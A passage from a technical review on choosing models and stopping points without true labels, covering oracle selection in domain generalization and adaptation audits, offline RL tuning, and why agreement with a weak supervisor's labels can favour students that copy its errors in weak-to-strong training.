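These differences are small, so some of the reshuffling is probably noise, but IRM's rise has a clear cause. IRM (invariant risk minimization) looks for features that support the same best classifier in every domain. Almost all of its improvement came from Colored MNIST, a set of artificially coloured digits in which the relation between image and label changes from domain to domain. When models were selected using held-out images from the training domains, all nine methods scored between 51.5% and 52.0%. With oracle selection, they scored between 57.6% and 70.2%, and IRM was the best. IRM's search had produced a much better model, but selection using labels from the training domains missed it. On the other six datasets, plain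 training beat IRM by an average of 1.8 points even under oracle selection.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete without a selection rule, and that its designers should be required to supply one. They accept oracle results as a step in research if researchers label them as such and limit access to the test domain. They released their test code as DomainBed, which let later papers report results in its format. *SAND-mask* (2021), for instance, gives a separate table for each selection rule and marks one of them "Oracle".

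Unsupervised domain adaptation is a little easier, because the model can also train on unlabelled data from the target domain. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined 49 papers from leading conferences, 35 of which had official code. The code for 33 of those 35 used target labels to choose models, and the code for 30 used all the target labels. Six papers reported using a rule that needs no target labels, but the code for five of them used the labels.

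Musgrave and colleagues then retrained methods from 20 papers, with 100 random settings for each method and task. Even with oracle selection for every method, the newer methods lost most of their lead. Papers from 2021 had reported an average advantage of up to 20.3 points over DANN, a 2016 method, on tasks from the OfficeHome dataset, but the largest gap in the new experiments was 7.9 points. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Musgrave and colleagues trained on fewer images and scored the models on held-out images. Still, much of the apparent progress seems to have come from comparing carefully tuned new methods with old ones that were tuned less carefully.

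Replacing the oracle with a rule that needs no target labels lowered accuracy by more than most of these methods had raised it. With one rule, which favors predictions that are individually confident and collectively varied, accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 points across 15 methods. By comparison, the best method's average lead over DANN on OfficeHome was 4.1 points. In the worst cases, a rule picked a model with 3.2% accuracy when the best available one had more than 95%.

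The drop in score from selecting without labels also varied between methods, enough to reverse some comparisons. With oracle selection, the method GVB beat BSP by 5.6 points on OfficeHome. Using the confidence-and-variety rule instead lowered GVB's score by 9.9 points and BSP's by only 1.2, which would put BSP about 3 points ahead. This is a rough estimate because the drops come from a different mix of tasks, but it suggests that a method that does better with oracle selection can do worse when it has to be tuned without labels.

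The field was slow to change. *Tune it the Right Way* (2021) had already recommended that researchers state their selection rule, publish its code and plot its score against true accuracy. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) reported that most papers still used an oracle, selecting models with ground-truth labels. It ranked eight alternatives on a million checkpoints, providing a large public comparison of selection rules as well as training methods.

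### Newer audits in reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns how to act only from recorded data, so trying out actions is equivalent to looking at true labels. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) found in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that earlier researchers had often done this extensively while tuning, without documenting it. Some had also used different hyperparameter ranges for each task, which in effect means proposing a new method for each one.

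Their remedy is to measure how each method's performance depends on the amount of tuning. They train 20 candidates for each method, drawing settings from the same range for every dataset. They then simulate a user who has eight of the candidates and a limited number of trial runs, each giving one noisy score, and plot how good the user's choice is after each trial. The plot shows how well a method does with a handful of trials and with hundreds. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) confirms that the problem is serious, reporting that tuning can substantially improve published baselines and change their ranking.

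*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a score for selecting without trials, computed from the recorded data alone. The score had a strong, statistically significant correlation with true performance on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. A user would still need to know whether it works on their own task.

Language-model researchers now face the same issue when they use reinforcement learning without correct answers. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) tests several such methods on mathematics and finds that all of them eventually collapse, so it stops each run at its highest validation accuracy. With this stopping rule, one method outperformed training on correct answers on two models. But locating that peak requires correct answers, and the training reward would not have helped. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) describes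 how a model rewarded for agreeing with its own majority vote can approach a perfect reward while its accuracy falls.

Even with a validation set, researchers may not pick the best checkpoint. In one set of 12 comparisons in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025), picking the checkpoint with the highest validation reward never gave the best result, while keeping the last checkpoint did twice. *AgentSSL* (2026) describes model selection without a large labelled validation set as an open challenge.

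### What carries over to weak labels

Much of this applies to weak-to-strong training. A new loss and plain finetuning need the same number of trials and the same selection rule, or the comparison partly measures tuning effort. It also helps to report the average score of all the candidates, which shows whether a selection rule is better than picking at random. Two reasonable rules did no better than random on ADAPET.

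The main difference is that Perez and colleagues had correct labels but too few of them, which made their estimates noisy, whereas weak labels are plentiful but can be wrong. A supervisor model can easily label 20,000 validation examples, enough to satisfy even the cautious bound of Oliver and colleagues, but the result precisely measures agreement with the supervisor rather than accuracy.

Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, and we have to choose between two students. Student A is right on 60 of every 70 questions the supervisor gets right and 20 of every 30 it gets wrong, so its accuracy is 80% and it agrees with the supervisor on 70% of questions. Student B is right on 66 of the 70 and 10 of the 30, so its accuracy is 76% and its agreement is 86%. If the two students disagree on 20% of questions, A would score higher on a set of 100 correct labels about four times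 in five, and on a set of 1,000 almost always. B scores higher on weak labels, and collecting more of them only makes the wrong choice more certain.

Of the older fields, research on distribution shift is the closest to weak-to-strong training. Like a set of held-out weak labels, a validation set from the training domains is large and easy to obtain but doesn't directly measure the performance that matters. Such a set worked tolerably on most of the datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried, where the relation between image and label stayed the same across domains. It failed on Colored MNIST, where a shortcut that worked in the training domains stopped working in the test domain. A student that learns to predict its supervisor's mistakes has learned a similar shortcut, which will raise its score on held-out weak labels. The comparison isn't exact, since the labels in Colored MNIST's training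 domains don't come from a less capable model, but in both cases the validation score hides the failure that the method is meant to prevent.

Researchers in the older fields can label some data from the target task, but this may not be possible in weak-to-strong training when people can't judge the task. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that anyone who really wanted to classify cartoons would collect a small labelled set of cartoons, and Musgrave and colleagues suggest that money spent on unreliable selection rules might be better spent on labelling.

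## When should training stop if there are no true labels?

Without true labels, developers have to use the weak labels and the training run itself to decide when to stop. The best stopping point can come early. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, the performance of student models much larger than their supervisors often peaked during the first pass over the data.

### How accuracy can fall during the first pass

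If the student's accuracy on the true labels declines during the first pass through the data, that doesn't fit the usual pattern of overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a model sees the same examples many times and memorises their labels, including the wrong ones, so its error keeps falling on the training examples but starts to rise on held-out ones. During the first pass, every update uses examples the student hasn't seen before. On average, such an update helps the student predict new weak labels as well as old ones.

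The student can get better at predicting weak labels while getting worse at the task, because some of the supervisor's errors follow a pattern. For example, a supervisor that judges whether product reviews are positive might mistake sarcastic praise for real praise. The student first learns what positive reviews look like. With more training, it also learns to label sarcastic praise "positive", which matches the supervisor's labels on new reviews but is wrong.

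Held-out weak labels can reveal memorisation, because memorising one label doesn't help a model predict another, but they can't reveal imitation of the weak supervisor. Both problems can occur when finetuning on limited data, which may be why Burns and colleagues got part of the benefit of stopping with true labels when they used weak labels to decide when to stop.

### A model with two directions

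A small linear model shows the effect exactly. Suppose the student's output is a weighted sum of two patterns in the input, or directions:

f(x) = a₁ · u₁(x) + a₂ · u₂(x)

The two patterns are uncorrelated and have the same average size (a mean square of 1). The correct answer is u₁(x), and the supervisor's answer is u₁(x) + 0.8 · u₂(x). Direction 1 therefore carries true signal, and direction 2 carries only supervisor error.

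The student starts with both weights at zero and trains by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It minimises the squared difference from the weak labels, and its supply of examples is unlimited, so it can't memorise any. Each weight then moves towards its value in the weak labels, at a speed proportional to the remaining distance:

da₁/dt = 1 · (1 − a₁)

da₂/dt = 0.1 · (0.8 − a₂)

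The rates 1 and 0.1 describe how strongly the student's existing features represent each direction. Here the student learns the true signal ten times as fast as the error, as we might hope if pretraining has already taught it most of the task. Solving the equations gives

a₁ = 1 − exp(−t)

a₂ = 0.8 · (1 − exp(−0.1t))

The mean squared error against the truth is (1 − a₁)² + a₂², and against the weak labels it is (1 − a₁)² + (0.8 − a₂)². Substituting the solutions:

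true error = exp(−2t) + 0.64 · (1 − exp(−0.1t))²

weak-label error = exp(−2t) + 0.64 · exp(−0.2t)

| Time t | True error | Weak-label error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.640 |
| 1 | 0.141 | 0.659 |
| 2.3 | 0.037 | 0.414 |
| 5 | 0.099 | 0.235 |
| 10 | 0.256 | 0.087 |
| 20 | 0.478 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 0.631 | 0.000 |

The true error is lowest at about t = 2.3, when the student has learned 90% of direction 1 and 21% of direction 2. The supervisor's error is 0.64 and a student trained on true labels would reach zero, so stopping there recovers 94% of the gap between them. After that, the true error climbs back towards 0.64 as the student becomes a copy of its supervisor. The weak-label error falls throughout training on both training and held-out examples, so validating on weak labels would never indicate a stopping point.

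Now suppose that direction 2 is part of the truth, so the correct answer is u₁(x) + 0.8 · u₂(x). The weak labels and every step of training are the same as before, but the true error now equals the weak-label error. Stopping at 2.3 leaves an error of 0.414 that further training would have removed. This can happen even with an imperfect supervisor. If the truth also included a pattern missing from the weak labels, that pattern would add the same amount to the student's error at every step and leave the best stopping point unchanged.

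In an intermediate case, direction 2 has a weight of 0.4 in the truth, half its weight in the weak labels. The best time to stop is then about 6.9. So the best stopping time for the same training run on the same weak labels could be 2.3, 6.9 or never, depending on facts missing from the data. Any rule that uses only the inputs, the weak labels and the student must stop at the same point in all three cases. To choose well, the rule needs a correct assumption about what the student learns late.

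### Errors that are easier or harder to learn

The rate at which the student learns the supervisor's error matters as much as the size of the error. In the first version of the model, where direction 2 is all error, changing only that rate gives:

| Rate for the error | Best time to stop | True error at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.39 |
| 10 | Never | 0.64 |

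In the last row, the student has copied the error before learning much of the truth, so stopping early would only reduce how much of the truth it learns.

Burns and colleagues found a similar dependence in real models. They flipped some of the true labels to make several sets that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. In one set they flipped labels at random, and in the others they flipped those of the longest questions, the shortest questions, the questions on which the strong ceiling was least confident, or those on which it was most confidently correct. They compared these sets with labels from an ordinary weak supervisor.

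One study tracked how often the student agreed with each kind of label during training on three datasets. With an ordinary supervisor, the student often generalized at first and then learned the supervisor's errors. When the errors fell on the longest questions, which is an easy pattern to pick up, the student began learning them much sooner. With random errors, generalization often improved until the end of training. The curves show agreement, not true accuracy, so we can't tell from them at which step each student was best, but they do show that two supervisors with the same accuracy can require different stopping points.

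Random errors are less harmful because nothing in the question predicts them. With enough examples they average out, and a student can fit them only by memorising. Burns and colleagues checked this in a simpler experiment on SciQ's science questions, training linear classifiers on one model's internal features. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could copy the supervisor perfectly. It ended up little better than its supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's labels with equally accurate ones containing random errors, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels.

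They also made copying trivial by giving the supervisor's answer in a sentence added to every question. Under plain training, the average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046. This resembles the last row of the table, although they didn't test whether stopping earlier would have helped.

In preliminary tests, Burns and colleagues found no significant improvement from four other ways of restraining the student that might avoid the need to choose a stopping point. They tried stronger weight decay, which pulls the model's weights towards zero; dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training; low-rank adaptation, which allows only a restricted kind of change to each layer; and averaging the weights over the course of training. They did not tune these methods carefully, and they suggest that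 such restraints could matter more when the student is good at fitting weak labels, as a future model trained on human text might be.

### What theory says about the best time to stop

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, extend the two-direction model to infinitely many directions. They study networks whose first layer has fixed random weights, so training changes only the output weights. The supervisor has a limited number of neurons and is as accurate as that number allows. The student has infinitely many neurons, starts at zero and trains on the supervisor's outputs. As in the two-direction model, the student's output along each direction i at time t is the supervisor's output multiplied by 1 − exp(−ψᵢt), where ψᵢ is the rate for that direction.

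Oliveira and Paquette take their setup from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, by Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025). In this setup, a student that never stops training becomes a copy of its supervisor. If it stops at the right time, its error can fall to roughly the square of the supervisor's, with both measured as a share of the size of the true answer. For example, a supervisor error of 0.01 could give a student error of about 0.0001. Oliveira and Paquette report that Medvedev and colleagues had proved that no stopping time can do better than the square.

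The right time to stop depends on how complicated the true answer is. In the theory, the true answer is made up of patterns of different degrees, with higher degrees depending on the input in more intricate ways. If the input has d dimensions, the time needed to learn patterns of degree k grows roughly as d^(k+1), so the student learns simple patterns long before intricate ones. The supervisor's remaining error lies mostly in patterns near the limit of what its neurons can represent. Training should therefore stop after the student has learned the most intricate part of the true answer but before it learns the patterns near the supervisor's limit. If the supervisor can represent the whole true answer and d is large, stopping at any point between those two times gives a large improvement.

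Someone who knew the supervisor's limit could use this result without true labels by stopping training a little before that limit. They would also have to know that the supervisor can represent the whole truth and that its errors lie in directions the student learns late. The theory assumes both, which is how it avoids the ambiguity of the two-direction model. A person supervising a language model has no guarantee that their own mistakes fit these assumptions.

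Even in this theory, a single stopping time may not suit every part of the truth. Oliveira and Paquette combine a large pattern of degree two with a small one of degree four. With either pattern alone, the student's error could reach the square of the supervisor's. With both, it can't, because by the time the student has learned the small pattern, it has also copied the supervisor's errors about the large one. Its best possible error is then the supervisor's raised to the power 5/3. Ignoring constant factors, a supervisor error of 0.001 allows a student error of 0.00001, compared with 0.000001 for the square. In another example, the small pattern lies beyond the supervisor's limit, and even the best stopping time improves on the supervisor by no more than a constant factor.

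These results concern squared error and an infinitely wide student. They also rest on approximate formulas. Oliveira and Paquette haven't proved that these formulas match the random networks, but their simulations agree closely with them.

In this theory, stopping is essential when data is unlimited. With limited data, the answer depends on the number of examples, as *From Linear to Nonlinear* shows for small image-style networks. Each input has three parts in random order. Two carry information about the label, each either easy or hard to learn, and the third is noise. The supervisor is a linear network that can't use the hard information, so it guesses on inputs with only that kind. But it correctly labels inputs with both kinds by using the easy part, and the student, a nonlinear network, can learn the hard information from those inputs.

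When examples are scarce relative to the noise, the student fits its training labels largely by memorising the noise in each input. The paper proves that training to the end can still work in this regime. The student also learns the hard information and beats its supervisor if it has enough examples, but not if it has too few.

When examples are abundant, the student learns both kinds of information before it memorises much. The paper proves that at some early step the student gives the true answer on every training example, including those the supervisor labelled wrongly. After that, the correctly labelled examples have almost no further effect on training, because the student already fits them well. The wrongly labelled ones still produce large updates, which can undo what the student has learned about the hard information. The paper offers this as an explanation for a decline seen in experiments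 but does not prove it.

In those experiments the supervisor was right 85.1% of the time. With 75 weak labels, the fully trained student did about as well as its supervisor. With 2,000, its accuracy rose late in training and ended above the supervisor's. With 20,000, it became almost perfect early on and then got worse. Always training to the end would therefore have worked with 2,000 labels but lost most of the gain with 20,000. The largest run could go over its data up to 10,000 times, so memorising may have contributed to its decline, unlike the decline Burns and colleagues saw within a single pass.

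A test on altered images of handwritten digits suggests the same thing. Every student trained for 300 passes over its data. Students beat their supervisor by 2.4 points with 1,000 weak labels but by only 0.7 with 2,500, so collecting more labels without changing the stopping point seems to have made the student worse. The evidence is weak because the students' accuracy varied by one to three points between the five runs at those sizes.

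### Stopping when the gradient looks like noise

Several stopping rules need no validation set. Their designers mostly wanted to save labelled data for training or to cope with random label errors.

Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, use the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the next update. A gradient computed from a limited dataset is partly an accident of which examples are in it. Their rule stops training when the gradient is no larger than such accidents would produce:

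1. For each of the model's D weights, compute the average gradient gₖ over the M training examples, and the variance vₖ of the gradient between examples.
2. Compute the ratio M · gₖ² / vₖ. If more data would show the true gradient to be zero, this ratio is 1 on average.
3. Average the ratio over all D weights, and stop when the result falls below 1.

When training uses small random batches, the batch size replaces M. If some groups of weights learn faster than others, the rule computes the average for each group separately.

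Mahsereci and colleagues tested the gradient rule on small problems with ordinary labels. On a breast cancer dataset with 200 training examples, they set 60 aside for validation, but the validation loss fell throughout and never indicated a stopping point. The gradient rule stopped training at a reasonable step, and because it could use all 200 examples, it reached a lower test loss than the run with 60 held out ever did. On handwritten digits, a validation set of 10,000 images was reliable, but the gradient rule did as well or better in three runs with small batches. It stopped slightly too early when each update used the full dataset.

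The rule relies on the model passing through a better point before it fits the training data. When Mahsereci and colleagues chose starting weights from which the model could not overfit, the rule stopped training too early. This is the same mistake as stopping at 2.3 in the second version of the two-direction model, where direction 2 is true.

With weak labels, the rule can also stop training too late. A pattern in the supervisor's errors affects many examples in the same way, so it produces a consistent gradient that doesn't look like noise. The two-direction model has unlimited data, so the gradient over all the data contains no noise, and the rule would let the student train until it had copied its supervisor.

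### Stopping when two runs converge

Vardasbi, de Rijke and Dehghani (2022), in *Intersection of Parallels as an Early Stopping Criterion*, train two copies of a model and watch how similar they become. For a linear model, the procedure is:

1. Start both copies from different random weights and train them on the same data.
2. After each pass, compute the cosine distance between their weight vectors. This is 1 when the vectors are at right angles, as two long random vectors nearly are, and 0 when they point the same way.
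3. Stop when the distance falls below 0.2.

The distance drops steeply at first and then levels off. Vardasbi and colleagues conjecture, with support from experiments, that both copies learn the general structure of the data during the steep drop and begin to fit its noise afterwards.

In a two-layer network, the copies' final weights aren't directly comparable, because each copy has learned different internal features. The rule therefore finds the final weights that best reproduce the second copy's predictions from the first copy's features, and compares them with the first copy's actual final weights.

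To test the rule, Vardasbi and colleagues replaced half of the training labels with random ones on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. They compared it with cross-validation, with the rule of Mahsereci and colleagues, and with gradient disparity, a rule by Forouzesh and Thiran that stops when updates from different batches increasingly conflict. The table gives test accuracy averaged over several model sizes and a range of learning rates:

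| Stopping rule | MNIST, linear | MNIST, two layers | CIFAR-10, linear | CIFAR-10, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two parallel runs | 93.9% | 94.7% | 43.1% | 44.5% |
| Cross-validation | 91.0% | 94.7% | 39.6% | 38.1% |
| Gradient disparity | 90.2% | 92.8% | 40.1% | 42.0% |
| Gradient compared with noise | 89.4% | 91.0% | 37.9% | 39.9% |
| Best pass according to test labels | 95.1% | 95.3% | 44.6% | 45.1% |

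The parallel runs had a selection regret of 0.6 to 1.5 points, compared with 4.3 to 6.7 for the rule based on gradient noise. They also came close to the best possible stop on two search-ranking datasets with ordinary human labels. However, Vardasbi and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.2 after seeing it work on these same four datasets, so true labels helped set it. They report that varying the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 made little difference.

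Random labels are a favourable test because a model has to memorise them one at a time, so it usually learns the general structure first and the errors later. But a weak supervisor's errors can be part of that structure. In the two-direction model, the difference between two copies shrinks at rates that depend only on the student's features. Both copies would therefore learn direction 2, and converge equally fast, whether it was true or false.

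The rule would also need a change to work on the language tasks of Burns and colleagues, who started the student's final layer from the weights the pretrained model already had for the tokens "0" and "1". Two copies would begin with identical final weights and a distance of zero, so the rule would stop before training had started. Each copy would need a random final layer instead. Vardasbi and colleagues recommend their rule mainly for linear and two-layer models, and suggest using it to train a linear classifier on top of a frozen pretrained model. Burns and colleagues ran weak-to-strong experiments with such classifiers and stopped training based on agreement with held-out weak labels, so the two rules could be compared directly in that setting.

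### Stopping when predictions settle

*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan et al., 2024) uses the model's predictions instead of its weights to decide when to stop. Its rule counts how many predictions on the training set change from one pass to the next, and stops training when that number reaches its first low point. The reasoning is that predictions settle once the model has learned the general structure, and start changing again when it begins to fit wrong labels.

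This rule needs a different version for a student that peaks during its first pass, because there is no earlier pass to compare with. One could save checkpoints every few hundred steps and compare their predictions on a fixed set of unlabelled questions. But the amount of change between checkpoints may never reach a low point and then rise. In the two-direction model, the student's outputs change more and more slowly throughout training, even as it shifts from learning the truth to learning the error. Waiting for the predictions to change faster again would mean training to the end.

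### Stopping after a fixed number of steps

The simplest rule is to stop after a small number of steps chosen in advance. This needs no second copy and no extra measurements, but choosing the number requires knowing roughly how fast the student learns. The number also depends on the learning rate, since doubling the rate gets the student to about the same point in half the steps.

A fixed budget doesn't have to be exact. In the first version of the two-direction model, stopping anywhere between about 1.2 and 5 keeps the true error below 0.1, compared with 0.64 for the supervisor. But if direction 2 is true, stopping in this range leaves an error of between 0.24 and 0.59.

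A user who can't tell which version they have could stop at a time that limits the error in both. At about t = 6.9, the student has learned half of direction 2, and the true error is 0.16 in either version. That is worse than the best stop for each version, but better than the 0.64 from training to the end when direction 2 is false, or the 0.41 from stopping at 2.3 when it is true. Choosing this time requires knowing that direction 2 is the doubtful one and how fast the student learns it. For a real language model, nobody has a list of doubtful directions, so the training budget usually comes from earlier experiments on tasks with true labels.

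## What does agreement with held-out weak labels select for?

A user can use weak-label validation, which keeps the candidate that best predicts held-out weak labels, instead of fixing the training budget in advance. On their language tasks, Burns and colleagues measured this by accuracy against the weak labels. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC) against the supervisor's labels instead of the true ones.

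Both scores give a student as much credit for repeating the supervisor's mistakes as for repeating its correct answers.

### What the score leaves out

Suppose the supervisor is right on a share a of yes-or-no questions. The student gives the same answer on a share p of the questions the supervisor gets right and a share q of those it gets wrong. Then

agreement = a · p + (1 − a) · q

With only two possible answers, a student that departs from a wrong weak label must be right:

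accuracy = a · p + (1 − a) · (1 − q)

Subtracting one line from the other gives

accuracy = agreement + (1 − a)(1 − 2q)

Weak-label validation ignores the last term. If every candidate repeats the same share of the supervisor's errors, the term is the same for all of them and ranking by agreement is safe. If they repeat different shares, the ranking can be wrong. Take two new students of a supervisor that is right 70% of the time:

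| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's correct answers matched (p) | 95% | 92% |
| Supervisor's errors repeated (q) | 60% | 30% |
| Agreement | 84.5% | 73.4% |
| Accuracy | 78.5% | 85.4% |

The rule picks Student A, with a selection regret of 6.9 points. Of A's 11.1-point lead in agreement, 9 points come from repeating errors in the weak labels and only 2.1 from correct answers.

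The risk depends on the supervisor's accuracy. With a 90% accurate supervisor, a one-point advantage in p outweighs a difference of up to 9 points in q. At 70% it outweighs only 2.3 points, and at 60% only 1.5. So agreement is least reliable with the least accurate supervisors, which may partly explain why Burns and colleagues lost more by stopping on weak labels when the gap between the two models was large.

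### When the errors are random

Now suppose the weak labels are true labels that somebody flipped at random, at a rate e. A student that answers correctly matches the label with probability 1 − e, and one that answers wrongly matches it with probability e, so

agreement = (1 − e) · accuracy + e · (1 − accuracy) = e + (1 − 2e) · accuracy

As long as e is below one half, a more accurate student also has higher expected agreement, so the rule is sound, but it needs more data. At e = 0.3, a five-point difference in accuracy becomes a two-point difference in agreement, so separating two students takes about six times as many weak labels as true ones. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) found very low correlations between accuracy on small noisy validation sets and accuracy on a clean test set.

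Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, extend part of this to any number of classes. They need two conditions:

- The chance of each wrong label depends only on the true class, and not on anything else about the example.
- Within each true class, the correct label is more common than any single wrong one.

Under these conditions, a perfect classifier, if one exists, has the highest possible agreement with the noisy labels, equal to the share of them that are correct. Any classifier whose agreement approaches that maximum must also approach perfect accuracy. This can hold even when most of the labels are wrong. With ten classes and errors spread evenly over the nine incorrect classes, the second condition holds until 90% of the labels are wrong.

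But the theorem is about the perfect classifier, and the two conditions don't guarantee that agreement will rank imperfect classifiers by accuracy, which is what a user needs. Suppose half the true answers are "yes", and the supervisor mislabels a random 40% of those but none of the "no" questions. A perfect student would have an agreement of 80%. A student that is right on 95% of the "yes" questions and 75% of the "no" questions has an accuracy of 85% and an agreement of 67%. A student that is right on 70% and 90% has a lower accuracy, 80%, but a higher agreement, 72%.

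EleutherAI's choice of AUC avoids this particular failure. Let α be the share of the supervisor's "yes" labels that are wrong, and β the share of its "no" labels that are wrong. If the errors are random within each true class, then

AUC against weak labels = (1 − α − β) · true AUC + (α + β)/2

So AUC preserves the order whenever α + β is below 1. In the example, counting ties as half, the more accurate student has an AUC of 0.75 and the other has 0.71. AUC may not preserve the order when the errors depend on the question.

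Chen and colleagues also tested noisy validation on CIFAR-10 photographs. They corrupted the labels, held out 5,000 of them, and kept the checkpoint that best predicted the held-out labels. With 40% of the labels changed at random, plain training reached 90.1% accuracy at that checkpoint and 74.2% at the final checkpoint. When similar classes, such as cats and dogs, were confused at the same rate, the figures were 89.1% and 79.5%. These are large gains, but the corruption was designed to satisfy the theorem's first condition.

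A more realistic test used Clothing1M, a dataset of a million clothing images with naturally occurring label errors. Choosing a checkpoint with 14,000 noisy labels gave 69.1% accuracy, compared with 69.0% with clean labels. However, the last checkpoint was only about one percentage point worse, so even a poor selection rule would have lost little accuracy.

### Why a weak model's errors are different

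A weak supervisor satisfies the first condition only if, among questions with the same true answer, its mistakes are unrelated to the questions' content. But a small language model is more likely to make mistakes on particular kinds of question, such as those with a double negative or a long passage. Burns and colleagues describe the errors in their weak labels as "instance-dependent" and much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

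If the supervisor's errors are random flips, the student repeats one only when it makes the same mistake independently, so q in the identity equals the student's overall error rate and falls as the student improves. If the errors follow a pattern, the student can learn it, and q can rise along with p. The student can also repeat the supervisor's errors without copying them, because a question that misleads the supervisor may also be hard for the student, and both models can fail on it for the same reason.

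Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021) measured a case of the reversal in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*. They compared two classifiers using ten-class photographs with 40% of the labels wrong, where the errors depended on the image. One classifier had first learned from unlabelled images. The other came from co-teaching, in which two networks choose training examples for each other.

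| Classifier | Accuracy on noisy labels | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on unlabelled images | 46.5% | 65.8% |
| Co-teaching | 45.9% | 69.9% |

Choosing by the noisy labels loses 4.1 points. The 0.6-point difference on those labels is small enough to be chance, but at best, scoring on them did not reveal a substantial difference in quality.

With more than two classes, a student can reject a wrong label and still be wrong. The identity therefore becomes accuracy = agreement + (1 − a)(r − q), where r is the share of mislabelled examples that the student gets right. If 60% of the validation labels were correct, r − q was about 0.48 for the first classifier and 0.60 for the second. Co-teaching's advantage was on the mislabelled images, where a correct answer counts as a mistake in the noisy score.

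*All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) reports the same kind of loss across 18 collections of models. Picking the model that scored best on noisy labels gave a regret of 0.96 to 15.93 points, with a median of about 3.7. The noisy labels were good enough to set a parameter of the paper's own selection method, but not to pick the best model.

Simulated errors can fail to reproduce the difficulty that real errors pose, even when they are meant to be realistic. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier trained on clean data to generate plausible wrong labels for medical images, but it draws each image's probability of being mislabelled at random, regardless of how hard the image is. With two classes there is only one possible wrong label, so the procedure would reduce to random flips. Success on such labels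 would be little evidence that weak-label validation works with a real supervisor on yes-or-no questions.

Real supervisors may combine both kinds of error. Burns and colleagues took a supervisor that the student could copy perfectly and added random noise to its labels. The student ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the noise, because it learned the systematic errors but not the random ones. Validation on such labels also selects for the systematic errors but not the random ones, since random flips don't change which candidate best matches the original supervisor.

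### What Burns and colleagues measured

Burns and colleagues compared students' answers with their supervisors' on test questions, separating the questions the supervisors got right from those they got wrong. Under plain training, agreement was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. A perfect student would agree with its supervisor only as often as the supervisor is right, so any agreement beyond that must come from repeated errors. In the two-class case, the share of the supervisor's errors that the student repeats, q, is at least (agreement − a)/(1 − a), where a is the supervisor's accuracy. If the supervisor is 70% accurate and agreement is 80%, the student repeats at least a third of the supervisor's errors.

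The confidence loss reduced agreement significantly, mostly by reducing the share of the supervisor's errors that the student repeated. In a few settings where it worked best, agreement fell below the student's true accuracy. By the identity, this happens on a two-class task exactly when the student repeats fewer than half of the supervisor's errors. It happened in only a few settings, which suggests that students usually repeated at least half.

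Burns and colleagues used weak-label validation only to choose among checkpoints of a run. By these measurements, using it to choose between plain training and the confidence loss would have favoured plain training in many of the cases where the confidence loss was much more accurate. It could also have favoured the wrong size of student, because larger students agreed less with their supervisors, especially on the supervisors' errors, but were generally more accurate on the language tasks.

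Low agreement isn't a reliable sign of quality either. On chess, agreement also fell as students grew, but so did PGR. A chess position has many possible moves, so a student can disagree with a wrong label and still choose a wrong move. In preliminary tests of ways to reduce imitation, adding random noise to the weak labels made students imitate the supervisor less closely, particularly early in training, but did not make them more accurate in the end.

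A student that copies every one of the supervisor's answers is the extreme case for weak-label validation. It has p = q = 1, so its agreement is 100%, the highest possible score, but its accuracy is only a. The experiment that added the supervisor's answer to every question came close to this case, and plain training there recovered almost none of the gap.

### When a worse fit means a better student

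In one theoretical setting, the correct choice is the opposite of the one weak-label validation makes. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) studies tasks where the answer is a number and relates the student's gain to its misfit, the mean squared difference between its outputs and its supervisor's. In the simplest case, where the student is linear, can represent the truth, and has fitted the weak labels as closely as it can,

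student's error = supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 0.30, a student with a misfit of 0.05 has an error of 0.25, and one with a misfit of 0.20 has an error of 0.10. The second student is better even though it fits the weak labels less closely, because everything it couldn't fit was supervisor error.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the relation between misfit and gain to classification with cross-entropy. The main result requires that blending any two possible students gives another possible student. This isn't true of most practical models, so the paper also studies blends of k models, with an extra error term that vanishes as k grows.

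Choosing the largest misfit would not be a safe rule, though, because a student that is undertrained, or too limited to represent the truth, also fits the weak labels badly. Li and Cai show for linear students that the gain is reduced by whatever part of the truth the student can't represent. To interpret the misfit, a user has to know whether the student is failing to reproduce the weak labels' errors or their correct answers.

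### Three partial repairs

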